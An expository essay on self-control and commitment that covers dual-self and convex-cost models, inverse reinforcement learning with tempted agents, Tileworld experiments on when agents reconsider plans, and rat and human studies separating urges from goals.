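Fudenberg and Levine also use the model to explain an experiment by Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999). Volunteers memorised a two-digit or seven-digit number, then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. When the real desserts were on the table, 63% of those remembering seven digits chose cake, compared with 41% of those remembering two. With photographs instead of real desserts, the figures were 45% and 42%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

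They suggest that memorising and resisting draw on the same limited capacity, and that the cost of using it is *convex*, meaning each extra unit costs more than the one before. Suppose the total cost is z²/3, where z is the mental load from other tasks plus the temptation resisted. With no other load, resisting the burger (v = 3) costs 3²/3 = 3, as before. With a load of 1, resisting it raises the cost from 1²/3 to 4²/3, an increase of 5. This is more than the salad's advantage of 4, so she eats the burger.

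The cake experiment doesn't show that the cost is convex. As Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge, a cost proportional to the temptation would fit the results equally well if each unit of temptation cost more to resist under load. The two versions differ in other choices:

- **Adding a third option.** Suppose the restaurant adds a milkshake with a u of 0 and a v of 6. With the convex cost and no load, the salad is now worth 10 − 6²/3 = −2, the burger 6 − 3²/3 = 3, and the milkshake 0. She switches from salad to burger because of a milkshake that she doesn't order. If the cost were simply 1 for each unit of temptation, the salad would be worth 4 and the burger 3, and she would still eat the salad.
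- **Making the meal uncertain.** Suppose she has a load of 1, the menu is back to salad and burger, and there is only an even chance that the kitchen will serve what she orders. The salad's expected advantage halves to 2, but the extra cost of choosing it falls from 5 to (2.5² − 1²)/3 = 1.75, so she orders the salad. A proportional cost would also halve, and her choice would stay the same.

The second pattern violates the independence axiom. Noor and Takeoka (2009) show in *Uphill Self-Control* that convex costs are still compatible with set-betweenness. In *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, Fudenberg and Levine argue that their model also accounts for experiments in which lowering the probability of a reward affected preference reversals.

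When the short-run self in the dual-self model cares only about the current period, the model's predictions depend heavily on how long a period is, and even adding periods in which nobody makes a decision can change them. In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) fix this technical flaw by giving the short-run self some concern for the future. They also add a mental resource that recent self-control affects, an idea close to the psychological hypothesis of ego depletion.

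### Which choices separate the models

The clearest sign that resisting temptation has a cost is that someone pays to remove an option she would not have taken. In discounting models, a person has a reason to pay to have a burger taken off the menu if she expects her preferences to reverse and lead her to eat it, but not if she is certain to eat the salad anyway.

It is hard to establish that she was certain she would resist. Suppose a diner resists the burger effortlessly one day in four, but on the other three days her preferences reverse and she eats it. She values the full menu at ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 6 = 7, so she would also pay 3 to have the burger removed. An observer who sees her pay, and then sees her eat salad on a good day, could easily conclude that she finds resisting costly. To distinguish the two cases, the observer has to know how often she eats the burger when it is on the menu.

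Both kinds of model predict that a person's choice can reverse between today and tomorrow, so observing a reversal doesn't distinguish them. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Peysakhovich, 2019) gives the example of a dieter choosing between a kale smoothie and a donut. Her deliberate "system 2" values the kale at 1 and the donut at −1, while her impulsive "system 1" values them at 0 and 1. Suppose overriding system 1 costs her 3 for each unit of pleasure it gives up. If she will eat immediately, the kale is worth 1 − 3 = −2 and the donut −1, so she takes the donut.

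Now suppose she is choosing tomorrow's snack. System 2 multiplies tomorrow's values by 0.99, and system 1 multiplies them by 0.6. The kale is worth 0.99 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.81 and the donut is worth −0.99, so she chooses the kale. Each system discounts at a constant rate, but together they produce the reversal that economists usually explain with hyperbolic discounting.

Deadlines are a better way to tell the two models apart. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, an agent must miss one of four increasingly good films to write a report, and a sophisticated agent writes it in the second week. Fudenberg and Levine calculate that their agent would not plan to do this. Waiting means giving up a better film, which is harder to resist, so she either writes the report in the first week or keeps putting it off, unless the two options are exactly equal.

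Gul and Pesendorfer show that when temptation is overwhelming, a person who always gives in, and knows it, behaves exactly like Strotz's agent, so the models can't be distinguished by behavior. Experiments with mental load don't distinguish them either, since Fudenberg and Levine accept that a present-bias model could explain the cake results if load lowers β, the weight on the future.

### A second agent, a cost or a mistake

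Suppose the restaurant stops serving burgers. How much this benefits a diner depends on what v represents:

| What v represents | Gain if v = 3 and she eats salad anyway | Gain if v = 5 and she would have eaten the burger |
|---|---|---|
| The effort of resisting | 3 | 4 |
| A tendency to make mistakes | 0 | 4 |
| The satisfaction of a second agent | 0 | −1 |

If v represents effort, removing the burger spares the first diner a struggle and gives the second a better meal. If v represents a tendency to make mistakes, the burger harms only those who eat it. Fudenberg and Levine mention a model of this kind by Bernheim and Rangel, in which an addict sometimes enters a "hot mode" and takes the drug regardless of what he wants when calmer. If v is the satisfaction of a second agent who counts equally, the burger provides 6 + 5 = 11 and the salad only 10, so removing the burger does slightly more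 harm than good.

The last interpretation is hard to accept literally. Shefrin and Thaler say only that people behave *as if* they had two sets of preferences, and Fudenberg and Levine allow that their two selves may be parts of one decision process. In their model, the long-run self's utility also includes the short-run self's present pleasures. Strotz's agent is harder to assess because she has different preferences at different times. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that removing an option can never be a clear improvement for her if a clear improvement must benefit all her selves.

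Effort and mistakes both occur in ordinary life. Someone who always resists chocolate would still rather not have it in the house, because resisting takes effort. A person who finds that she has eaten half a bowl of crisps without noticing has made something more like a mistake. Choices alone may not distinguish the two cases. Fudenberg and Levine note that regret over a mistake may look much the same as regret over something done when self-control was unusually hard.

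Both interpretations assume that u, the considered ranking, measures what is good for the person. That is reasonable when the temptation is a burger, but not for Emily, the chemistry student whose restlessness was a better guide than her judgement. An economist who assigned her restlessness to v, the temptation ranking, would count every extra year she stayed in the program as successful self-control.

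Restrictions can also backfire when u is right. Fudenberg and Levine imagine a law that lets shops sell cigarettes only on the first day of each month. Some smokers who now buy single packs to limit their temptation would have to stock up for the month, and with all those cigarettes at home they would smoke more.

### Inferring goals from what people do

A person's choice from a menu shows only which item has the highest u + v. The diner who eats the burger when v is 5 makes the same choice as someone with no urges who values a burger at 11 and a salad at 10. Their choices between menus would differ, because only the diner with the urge would pay to have the burger removed. But most records of behaviour show what people took, not which options they wanted removed.

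Agents who give in to temptation are a problem for *inverse reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's objective from its actions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict this person's smoking accurately and still be wrong about what they value.

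Evans and colleagues wrote a program that calculates how likely each of many possible agents is, given the observed behaviour. The agents differ in their tastes, beliefs, discounting and tendency to act at random. In one test, a simulated agent called Alice heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. According to the program, either she acts very randomly or she failed to foresee the temptation. If she failed to foresee it, she must prefer the café, since she set out for it, but not by much, since she didn't reach it.

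In another test, an agent visited a donut shop on two outings and took a long detour to the café on a third. A program that did not account for temptation inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the detour as random error. The new program put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59. Of 50 volunteers who saw the same three outings, 54% (±7 points) thought the agent preferred the café. That is compatible with an even split, so the result shows that people don't simply count visits, but it doesn't show that they can reliably identify the agent's preference.

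When other volunteers explained single outings without knowing anything about the agent, they cited false beliefs or ordinary tastes more often than temptation. For example, someone who takes the detour may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

Peysakhovich tested the same kind of inference on simulated agents with two systems. The agents moved around a grid with a donut and a kale smoothie, and often took a roundabout path to the kale to avoid the donut. Under standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes a single rational planner, the agents appeared to like donuts, because those that started near the donut ate it. An assistant relying on this result would offer them donuts when they would be better off with nothing.

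Programs that used the correct two-system model correctly inferred that only system 1 liked donuts. Programs that used a slightly wrong model were less reliable. In one version of the model, system 1 expected to get its way later, and in the other it foresaw that system 2 would resist. A program that assumed the first version drew the wrong conclusion about agents of the second kind, while a program that assumed the second version still got the order of preferences right for agents of the first kind. The programs were also given large amounts of data and the true discount rates, neither of which is likely to be available for real people.

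The same mistake can affect entertainment and social media platforms. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare these platforms to a host who sees a guest finish the potato chips and refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In their model, a viewer may continue to the next video because of an urge, whether or not she still wants to watch.

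Suppose each video is worth 2 to her until she has had enough, and nothing afterwards. Each also takes up time worth 1, and after each video there is a 10% chance that she has had enough. If she always stops at that point, she watches 10 videos on average and gains 10. If an urge makes her watch another after half of all videos, whether or not she has had enough, she watches 11 and gains 9. If it does so after 90% of them, she watches 19 and gains only 1. At 95% she would watch 29 and lose 9, so if she foresees this, she doesn't open the app. A company that measured enjoyment by viewing time would therefore record more enjoyment as the urge grew stronger, until she stopped using the app.

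More data about an agent's behaviour can't always reveal its rewards. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of an agent who can buy a gym membership (worth −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). She discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward one step away by 2 and a reward two steps away by 3. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys the membership if she is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee that her preferences will change. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home instead.

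Imagine another woman who simply likes having a gym membership. Buying it is worth 1 to her, exercising is worth −1.5, and the benefits of exercise are worth 1. She plans to buy the membership and go home, which is worth 1, and exercising would be worth −1.5 + 1/2 = −1. The two women therefore face identical trade-offs at both decisions. They will behave the same way, even if each occasionally makes a random error that is more likely when it does her less harm. But without discounting, the first would gain 14 by exercising and the second would lose 0.5, so making them both exercise would help only the first.

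Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity exists in nearly all tasks of limited length. An observer who has unlimited data and knows exactly how an agent discounts may still be unable to work out what the agent would do if she discounted at a constant rate. Offering the two women a contract that commits them to exercise would provide a clue. The first would sign without complaint, because she already expects to exercise, while the second would prefer not to sign. But the observer would still have to rule out that the first woman signed only because she enjoys signing contracts.

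## Simulated agents that must decide when to reconsider a plan

Real agents need time to deliberate, and the world may change while they do. Economists' models of temptation leave this out by assuming that an agent works out its best plan instantly. An agent that reconsidered its plans at every new event would get little done, but one that never reconsidered them would miss opportunities and pursue goals that had become impossible. Since the late 1980s, computer scientists have used simulated agents to study how often an agent should reconsider its plans.

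### The parts of a planning agent

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turns Bratman's theory of intention into an influential high-level design for a program that must decide when to reconsider its plans. Existing planning programs could search for a series of actions that would achieve a goal, but their designers usually assumed that nothing would change during the search. Decision theory explained how to choose between options but not where the options came from. Bratman and colleagues wanted an agent that could both find options and choose between them in a changing world.

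The agent has beliefs, desires, a library of recipes for achieving results, and the plans it has adopted, which consist of intentions. Researchers call this a belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. As in Bratman's theory of intention, the plans are usually partial, because circumstances may change before the details matter.

The agent's reasoning has five parts:

1. Means-end reasoning looks for ways to complete existing plans. If the agent intends to read a certain book today, this process proposes going to the library or to a bookshop.
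2. An "opportunity analyser" proposes options when something in the world changes, whether or not they serve an existing plan. For example, a friend might call to suggest seeing a film.
3. A filter removes options that are incompatible with the agent's plans. If the agent has a meeting at one o'clock, the filter removes a film that starts at half past twelve.
4. An override runs alongside the filter and applies a quick test to the incompatible options. If an option passes, the agent reopens the intention that conflicts with it.
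5. Deliberation weighs the remaining options against each other and produces a new intention, which becomes part of the agent's plans.

A plan saves thought in two ways. It gives the agent a definite problem to work on, such as how to get a book, and it lets the agent ignore most other options. Leaving a plan incomplete also keeps more options open. If the agent plans to spend all its cash at lunch, that rules out paying cash for a book, but not buying one, since the agent could use a card.

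The filter has to be fast, so it may have to be rough. It might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. Bratman and colleagues accept that such a filter may let through some options that conflict with the agent's plans and block others that don't.

### Why the override must sometimes be wrong

The override has to take less time than deliberation, or it would save nothing. Suppose ten unexpected options turn up in a day. Switching to two of them would gain the agent 30 points each, and switching to the others would gain nothing. Deliberating about an option takes time worth 5 points. An agent that deliberates about all ten gains 60 points and loses 50, for a net gain of 10.

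Now suppose the agent has a quick test that takes half a point per option and lets through one good option and one useless one. The agent gains only 30 points, but it loses just 5 to testing and 10 to deliberating, for a net gain of 15. The test leaves the agent better off even though it misses half of the good opportunities.

A perfect override would let an option through only when switching was worthwhile, so the agent could switch without deliberating. Bratman and colleagues conclude that a designer can reduce the override's mistakes but can't eliminate them. They illustrate the possible outcomes with Rosie, a robot that goes to repair a faulty computer screen. Rosie expects to replace the picture tube and brings a new one.

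| What Rosie discovers | What Rosie does | Does this pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, because this is much cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, because deliberating costs more than the repair saves |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No, because the plan stays the same |
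| There is a spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Ignores it | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare tube, and comparing the two would be easy | Ignores it | No |
| There is a slightly better spare tube, but comparing the two would delay important work | Ignores it | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie installs the worse tube and would have chosen the other after deliberating. But deliberating and switching would have been worse overall than going ahead, so the case does not count against the design.

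Making Rosie less likely to waste time deliberating also makes it more likely to miss a worthwhile option. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever it finds an alternative to replacing one, even though this will sometimes waste time. If the spare tubes are all much alike, Rosie should probably ignore the option of using a different one. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it stricter after too much fruitless deliberation and looser after too many missed opportunities.

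The right test of an override is therefore how well it works over many cases, much as Bratman judges people's habits of not reconsidering mainly by their consequences.

### A threshold for reopening a plan

Bratman and colleagues did not specify what test the override should use. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette supplied one in 1990 for a simulated environment called Tileworld. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (Fabrizio Cariani, 2024) describes this environment, a grid on which holes appear at unpredictable times and places. Each hole is worth a certain number of points, which an agent earns by filling it with tiles. Obstacles block some of the squares. Pollack and Ringuette intended Tileworld as an abstract version of a robot delivering messages around an office.

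Their agent commits to filling one hole at a time. When another hole appears, the agent reopens its plan only if

points for the new hole − points for the current target > v

where v is a threshold that the experimenter chooses. An agent with a high threshold seldom reconsiders. If v is minus infinity, every new hole leads to deliberation.

When deliberating, the agent can consider distance as well as points. In one version, it divides a hole's points by the sum of its distance to the hole and twice the total distance between the hole and the tiles needed to fill it. If the agent can fill a hole just by reaching it, without tiles, the result is the number of points per step.

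Suppose the threshold is 20 and the agent is heading for a hole worth 50 points that is 5 steps away. A hole worth 60 points appears, but the agent ignores it because the difference is only 10. Then a hole worth 80 points appears 10 steps away. The difference is 30, so the agent deliberates. The new hole offers 80/10 = 8 points per step and the current target offers 50/5 = 10, so the agent keeps its original plan. It reconsidered its intention without revising it, so the time it spent deliberating was wasted.

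Ignoring the 60-point hole may also have been a mistake. If that hole was 2 steps away, it offered 30 points per step, three times as much as the current target. Lowering the threshold to 5 would have made the agent consider it, but the agent would then also stop to consider a 60-point hole on the far side of the grid. No threshold on points alone can avoid both errors, because how good a target is also depends on its distance.

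### Bold and cautious agents

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simpler Tileworld to measure how much commitment helps. They removed the tiles, so an agent could score just by reaching a hole. The agent always knew where the holes were and planned a route to one hole at a time. Holes could appear or vanish while it was planning. Kinny and Georgeff varied how long planning took and how fast the world changed.

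One study compared simulated agents that differed in how long they followed a plan before making a new one. A cautious agent replanned after every step, a normal agent after a fixed number of steps, and a bold agent only after completing its plan. In slowly changing worlds, the bold agent did better because it wasted no time replanning. In worlds that changed very quickly, a cautious agent could do better.

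A bold agent of this kind keeps walking toward a hole after it has vanished. Kinny and Georgeff also tested a bold agent that replanned as soon as its target vanished, and it beat the more cautious agents throughout that comparison. This suggests that caution had helped in fast worlds largely because it stopped the agent from pursuing targets that no longer existed. The improved agent got this benefit from a single check that took little computation and worked much like an override.

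The simple Tileworld gave agents little to deliberate about, because every goal was the same type and filling a hole earned the same points however the agent did it. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer version. Agents had to refuel, and could stockpile tiles as well as fill holes. Tiles and holes had shapes, and an agent earned more for filling a hole with a tile that matched its shape. It could carry several tiles at once but burned more fuel if it did.

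Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 speeds of change in the simulated world, with 51 trials for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its current plan, while the least committed stopped to assess every change it noticed. The most committed agent had the higher average score at every speed. The advantage was not enormous, but it was statistically significant except at the slowest and fastest speeds. In the slowest world, scores varied widely from trial to trial, and in the fastest, both agents failed at almost everything.

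The advantage of commitment grew as the world sped up, reached a peak, and then shrank. Pollack's explanation is that ignoring new options saves little time in a slow world, where few appear and the agent has long enough to consider them. In a faster world, more options appear and there is less time for each, so ignoring them saves more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so missing a good one matters more. Above a certain speed, the loss from missed options grows faster than the savings. Pollack also found that beyond a certain point, making an agent more committed brought no further improvement.

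### Letting the agent choose

The best level of commitment depends on how fast the world changes, which a designer may not know in advance. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, therefore built an agent that decides at each step whether to deliberate. Their Tileworld was a grid with sides of 20 squares and no tiles, and deliberation meant choosing the nearest hole. The agent follows its plan as long as

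distance to its target < average distance to a square on the grid / number of new holes

where the number of new holes is an estimate of how many have appeared since the agent last deliberated. Suppose the average distance is 10 steps and about four holes have appeared. The right-hand side is then 2.5, which is a rough guess at how far away the nearest new hole might be. If the target is 2 steps away, the agent keeps going. If it is 6 steps away, the agent deliberates, because there is a good chance that a new hole is closer.

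Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a cautious agent, which replanned before every step, and a bold agent, which never replanned in the middle of a plan. They measured the share of the available score that each agent earned. When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one until the world took about 28 steps for every step the agent took. At that speed, a hole lasted about 9 to 34 of the agent's steps. The cautious agent did better than the bold one in faster worlds, and the adaptive agent beat both at every speed.

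When planning took longer, the cautious agent's score fell most. If a plan took four time steps to make, for example, the agent spent four steps planning for every step it moved. The adaptive agent now scored about the same as the bold one, but Schut and Wooldridge argue that it was still better because it moved much less. This is a weak argument, since moving used up only time in the simulation, and an agent that spends longer planning will also move less.

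The bold agent was also a weak baseline, because it didn't check whether its target had vanished, and that check had made a large difference in Kinny and Georgeff's experiments. Some of the adaptive agent's success in fast-changing worlds may have come from abandoning targets that had vanished. Schut and Wooldridge also told the adaptive agent how often new holes appeared on average, which a real agent might not know.

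Saving time can't explain all of these results, because the bold agent beat the cautious one in worlds that changed slowly even when planning was instantaneous. Schut and Wooldridge say only that it is natural to keep a plan when little is likely to change, which doesn't explain why replanning would do any harm when it takes no time.

### How far commitment falls short of the best policy

These experiments rank agents against each other but don't show how close any of them comes to the best possible performance. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tried to find out by calculating an optimal policy, which specifies the best action in every possible situation. An agent with such a policy never has to deliberate, because it can look up what to do at each step.

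The difficulty is the number of possible situations. On an n × n grid, the agent can be on any of n² squares, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so there are n² × 2^(n²) situations. That is about a million for a 4 × 4 grid, 839 million for a 5 × 5 grid, and 10^123 for a 20 × 20 grid. Simari and Parsons estimated that a 4 × 4 or 5 × 5 grid was the limit for direct calculation on an ordinary computer of the time.

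For larger grids, they used approximations. One included only the few nearest holes, and another combined four solved grids into a small window that moved with the agent. They compared agents using these approximations with Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive planner. On a 7-by-7 grid, an agent that tracked the three nearest holes beat the planner, even when planning took no time. On a 20-by-20 grid, the planner was far better when the world changed slowly and at least as good when it changed quickly.

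The planner did well on the large grid because it could consider every hole, while the window agent could see only three squares in each direction. Simari and Parsons call their approximations "somewhat crude", and a better one might beat the planner on the large grid too. Still, their results fit Bratman's view that commitment is useful to agents with limited resources. Committing to a plan made the agent do worse on the small grid, where a good policy could be computed, but it let the agent act sensibly on the large grid, which was too complicated to solve.

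More computing power reduces an agent's need to commit to a plan in some tasks, but probably not in others, such as Cariani's examples of deciding when to change the subject in a conversation and how to finish a partly written script. The options in these tasks are so open-ended that an agent can't keep reviewing them all.

### Cariani's rule

Cariani argues that the earlier rules are either too closely tied to one task or too computationally demanding. Pollack and Ringuette's rule fails even in a slightly different version of Tileworld. Suppose an agent has 99 points, its goal is to reach 100 as early as possible, and it is heading for a 5-point hole. A 1-point hole then appears close by. Filling the new hole would achieve the goal sooner, but an agent following the rule compares 1 point with 5 and ignores it.

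Cariani also objects that Kinny and Georgeff's agents reconsider after a set amount of time, when they should do so in response to relevant changes. An agent heading for a 7-point hole can ignore a new 2-point hole but should perhaps think about a 9-point one. This is a fair criticism of the cautious and normal agents, but it doesn't apply to the bold agent that replans when its target vanishes, since that agent responds to an event.

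Schut and Wooldridge's rule responds to changes in the world, but it ignores how much each hole is worth and where the new holes are. Ignoring the values did no harm in their 2001 experiments, because every hole was worth 10 points, but it would in most other tasks. Cariani also doubts their description of the rule as "metareasoning", or reasoning about whether to reason, because the agent only compares two rough measurements. This second objection is about what to call the rule, not how well it works.

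To make the override more general, Cariani has it compare the two options on only some of the features that make an option desirable, which he calls *determinants*. Deliberation plausibly compares how desirable the options are overall, so an override that did the same would take almost as much computation as the process it is supposed to save. In Tileworld, the determinants include a hole's points and its distance. A determinant is *known* if the agent can assess it with little or no effort. If an agent could see a hole's points only from within 5 steps, the points of more distant holes would not be known determinants, and the override would ignore them.

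An option o triggers the override if it is much better than the agent's current intention in at least one known determinant. Formally, there must be some known determinant dᵢ for which

dᵢ(o) − dᵢ(A(Q(o))) > τᵢ

Here Q(o) is the question that option o answers, such as "Which hole should I fill?", and A(Q(o)) is the answer the agent has already settled on. Each determinant has its own threshold τᵢ. If the agent is heading for a 5-point hole when a 7-point hole appears, the difference in points is 2, so the agent deliberates only if its threshold for points is below 2. If the agent has not yet settled on an answer, the option stays filtered out until the question comes up during ordinary planning.

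Pollack and Ringuette's rule is a special case based only on points. Adding distance would help their agent in the earlier example, where it was heading for a 50-point hole 5 steps away and ignored a 60-point hole 2 steps away. If the agent also reconsidered whenever a new hole was more than 2 steps closer than its target, it would consider the 60-point hole, which is 3 steps closer.

But the extra test introduces new errors. A 1-point hole 2 steps away would also trigger deliberation, though it offers only half a point per step. A 65-point hole 4 steps away would fail both tests because it is only 15 points better and 1 step closer than the current target, even though it offers 16.25 points per step rather than 10. Cariani expects an override to make mistakes, so these cases don't refute the proposal, but they show that its success depends on the choice of determinants and thresholds. Cariani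 gives no general method for choosing them.

The same difficulty arises in Cariani's own example of an agent that has 99 points and wants exactly 100. The agent is heading for a 3-point hole 10 steps away when a 1-point hole appears 5 steps away. The new hole is worth less and may not be close enough to pass the distance test. Cariani suggests treating the goal of reaching 100 points as a separate determinant. This would work, but the designer has to foresee that the goal will matter. The formula applies to any task, but the designer must still work out its inputs for each one.

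Some agents don't calculate desirability from a list of features. Cariani suggests that such an agent could keep a rough model of its own preferences, use the model to decide when to reconsider, and use its actual preferences when it deliberates. The idea comes from programs that give approximate explanations of other programs' decisions. Cariani has not tested the proposal in simulations, and calls comparing it with rival proposals in Tileworld and elsewhere an urgent next step.

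### What Tileworld agents never face

In all of these simulations, the only drawback of reconsidering a plan is the time it takes. A Tileworld agent deliberates as well when it reconsiders a plan as it did when it made the plan. This is a good model of Rosie, but a poor model of a smoker whose judgement shifts when someone offers her a cigarette at a party. Even if she thought the question through in a few seconds, she could reach a conclusion that she would reject the next morning.

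A Tileworld agent's ranking of two holes can change as it moves, because the time it needs to reach each hole changes. A small hole that ranked low from across the grid may offer the most points per step once the agent is next to it. The agent still aims to score as many points as possible, and being close to a hole never makes it overestimate the hole's value.

The experiments therefore support keeping plans as a way to save computation, but they can't show whether commitment protects an agent from temptation. To test that, a researcher would have to build an agent whose valuations become distorted when a reward is near, and score its choices by its undistorted valuations. Results from small programs with an explicit list of intentions also might not apply to language-model agents, which may have no such list.

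An override that works well in Tileworld could harm an agent whose judgement shifts. At the party, smoking offers much more immediate pleasure than refusing, and the smoker can tell this without effort. If immediate pleasure counts as a determinant, Cariani's rule will lead her to reconsider her resolution just when her judgement is least reliable. Cariani designed the rule for artificial agents and leaves open whether it suits people. To protect the smoker, an override would have to treat some attractive options as reasons not to reconsider.

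## Laboratory experiments that separate urges from goals

Unlike a programmer, who can read a Tileworld agent's goal in its code, a psychologist has to infer what a rat or a person is pursuing from behavior. The same action might result from an urge, a goal or a habit. One way to tell these causes apart is to change a single thing, such as how hungry an animal is, and see which of its actions change.

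### Hunger and the lever

Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson used this method on rats in the early 1990s. In one experiment, Balleine taught rats that weren't hungry to press a lever for a new kind of food, which they collected from a tray. He then made them hungry and let them press the lever again, but delivered no food, so they couldn't learn during the test how good it was when they were hungry. They visited the tray more often straight away, but pressed the lever no more than rats that weren't hungry. Only rats that had already eaten the food while hungry pressed more.

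The reverse shift, from hunger to fullness, produced the same separation. Rats that had learned to press the lever while hungry visited the tray less once they were full, but they kept pressing unless they had previously eaten the food while full.

On Balleine and Dickinson's account, the two actions depend on different kinds of motivation. Rats go to the tray because they associate it with food, and hunger strengthens this response directly. They press the lever because they expect it to produce a particular food, and how much they press depends on the value they have stored for that food. Hunger doesn't change the stored value until the rats have eaten the food while hungry. Psychologists call this process incentive learning.

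Balleine and Dickinson saw similar effects when they used illness to give rats an aversion to the food. The rats visited the tray less whether or not they had tasted the food again, but they generally pressed the lever less only if they had. The separation isn't perfect, since the psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats cut back on an action they had learned for a food even without tasting it again.

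A LessWrong post, *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, describes a related result with thirst. Thirsty rats strongly preferred a lever that produced sugar-water to a chain that produced food pellets, but only if they had drunk sugar-water while thirsty before. The post contrasts this with another experiment, in which rats that were short of salt acted as if they knew salty water would now satisfy them, although they had never drunk it while short of salt. The two results are compatible if seeking the salt was like going to the tray, which bodily need can affect immediately.

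Cues for food can also make a rat work harder. In some experiments, a cue for a particular food still made rats press a lever more for that food after they had eaten their fill of it, although they pressed much less overall. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues gave rats a drug that blocks dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, and cues no longer made the rats approach the food or press the lever more. The paper's title indicates that incentive learning depends on dopamine in a different way, which is further evidence for two processes.

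Going to the tray resembles acting on an urge because it responds directly to a need and a cue, while pressing the lever resembles pursuing a goal because it depends on how much the rat values the outcome. The resemblance is limited, since nobody knows what the rats feel, and a rat can value food without having adopted it as an aim. The newly hungry rat's visits to the tray reflect its needs better than its lever pressing does, much as Emily's restlessness reflected her situation better than her judgement did. The experiments therefore don't fit the idea that urges are foolish and goals are wise.

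### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separated the motivation to get something from the pleasure of having it. He measured pleasure in rats by how much they smacked their lips, a reaction human infants share. Stimulating one area of the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, made rats smack their lips more over their food, but they didn't eat more of it. Stimulating another area made them eat more vigorously and work harder for food, without changing how much they smacked their lips. Berridge and his colleague Morten Kringelbach call the pleasure "liking" and the motivation "wanting".

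Something similar may happen in people. In older studies, patients had electrodes near the striatum and a button that delivered a brief current. They pressed it almost continually, sometimes doing nothing else. They showed little sign of enjoyment and mostly reported an urge to press the button again, although researchers at first thought they had found the brain's pleasure centre.

These findings support the commenter who told Salamon that a strong urge can persist in someone who expects no satisfaction from acting on it. In the late stages of some addictions, people crave a drug they neither enjoy nor expect to enjoy.

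The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *Liking versus Wanting* that this kind of "wanting" is really a goal or an intention. (He left the paper unpublished after a reviewer pointed out how much it overlapped with a chapter by Berridge and Richard Holton.) He first considers two other explanations:

- **Habit.** A habit links a cue directly to a familiar action. But an addict who usually injects a drug will be satisfied with snorting it, so what the addict wants is the drug rather than the usual movements. People also seldom get upset when something interrupts a habit, whereas an addict who can't get the drug may become very distressed.
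- **Emotion.** Fear can make a hiker want to run from a black bear, even if the hiker knows that the best response is to confront it and make noise. But an urge to run is an urge to do one thing, whereas an addict may make elaborate plans and use whatever means will work.

Carruthers concludes that the addict has the goal of taking the drug, and that distress comes from failing to achieve it. People usually form goals by imagining their options and noticing which appeal to them. But he thinks a cue can also create a goal directly, without the person imagining anything good about the result. When he plays solitaire, for example, he decides that this game will be the last, then finds himself playing another, although he is bored and wouldn't mind going back to work.

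Carruthers's evidence that goals can arise in this way comes partly from rats. A rat that has learned to pull a chain for food will keep pulling after treatment that would make the food disgusting, until it tastes the food again. A person would only have to think of the food to be put off. He infers that the rat doesn't decide by imagining the food, and that the sight of the chain is enough to give it the goal of getting food.

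This is a weak model for addiction. The rat stops pulling once it has tasted the food, but an addict may have taken the drug many times without enjoying it and still want more. The rat might also expect to like the food, because it has not yet learned otherwise. Wassum and colleagues' results add to the doubt by suggesting that the motivation that cues produce and the value an animal learns by eating are separate processes. Carruthers uses evidence about learned value to explain what seems to be motivation from cues.

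Carruthers is right that a craving can direct flexible planning, which makes it more goal-like than an itch. But on the stricter definition, a goal is an outcome the agent has adopted, and he allows that the addict may already have decided to give up the drug. So the craving is better described as an urge that can direct planning. This also explains why cravings are harder to resist than habits, because someone can interrupt a familiar movement, but a craving will lead them to think of another way to get the drug.

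### Two restaurants at equal distances

Experiments with people have concentrated on goals, particularly on whether choosing a goal changes behaviour in ways that desire alone doesn't. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had people use the arrow keys to steer a hungry character around a 15 × 15 grid with two restaurants. The instructions were to reach either restaurant as quickly and in as few steps as possible, with no mention of intentions or commitment. Efficient players earned a bonus.

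Cheng and colleagues compared the players with a computer planner that maximised expected reward, apart from occasional random errors. At each step, the planner calculated the best move from its current position, with no memory of where it had been heading.

In the first experiment, 50 students played ten rounds, each starting at an equal distance from the two restaurants. They knew that each step had a 10% chance of sending the character to the wrong square. In the last round, the program waited for the first step that revealed which restaurant the player was heading for, and moved the character one square in the opposite direction instead. If the character had been equally far from both restaurants before that step, the player's original target was now two steps further away than the other restaurant.

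Of the 50 students, 35 still went to their original restaurant. The planner never did so in its 50 runs. No student reported suspecting that this push wasn't random.

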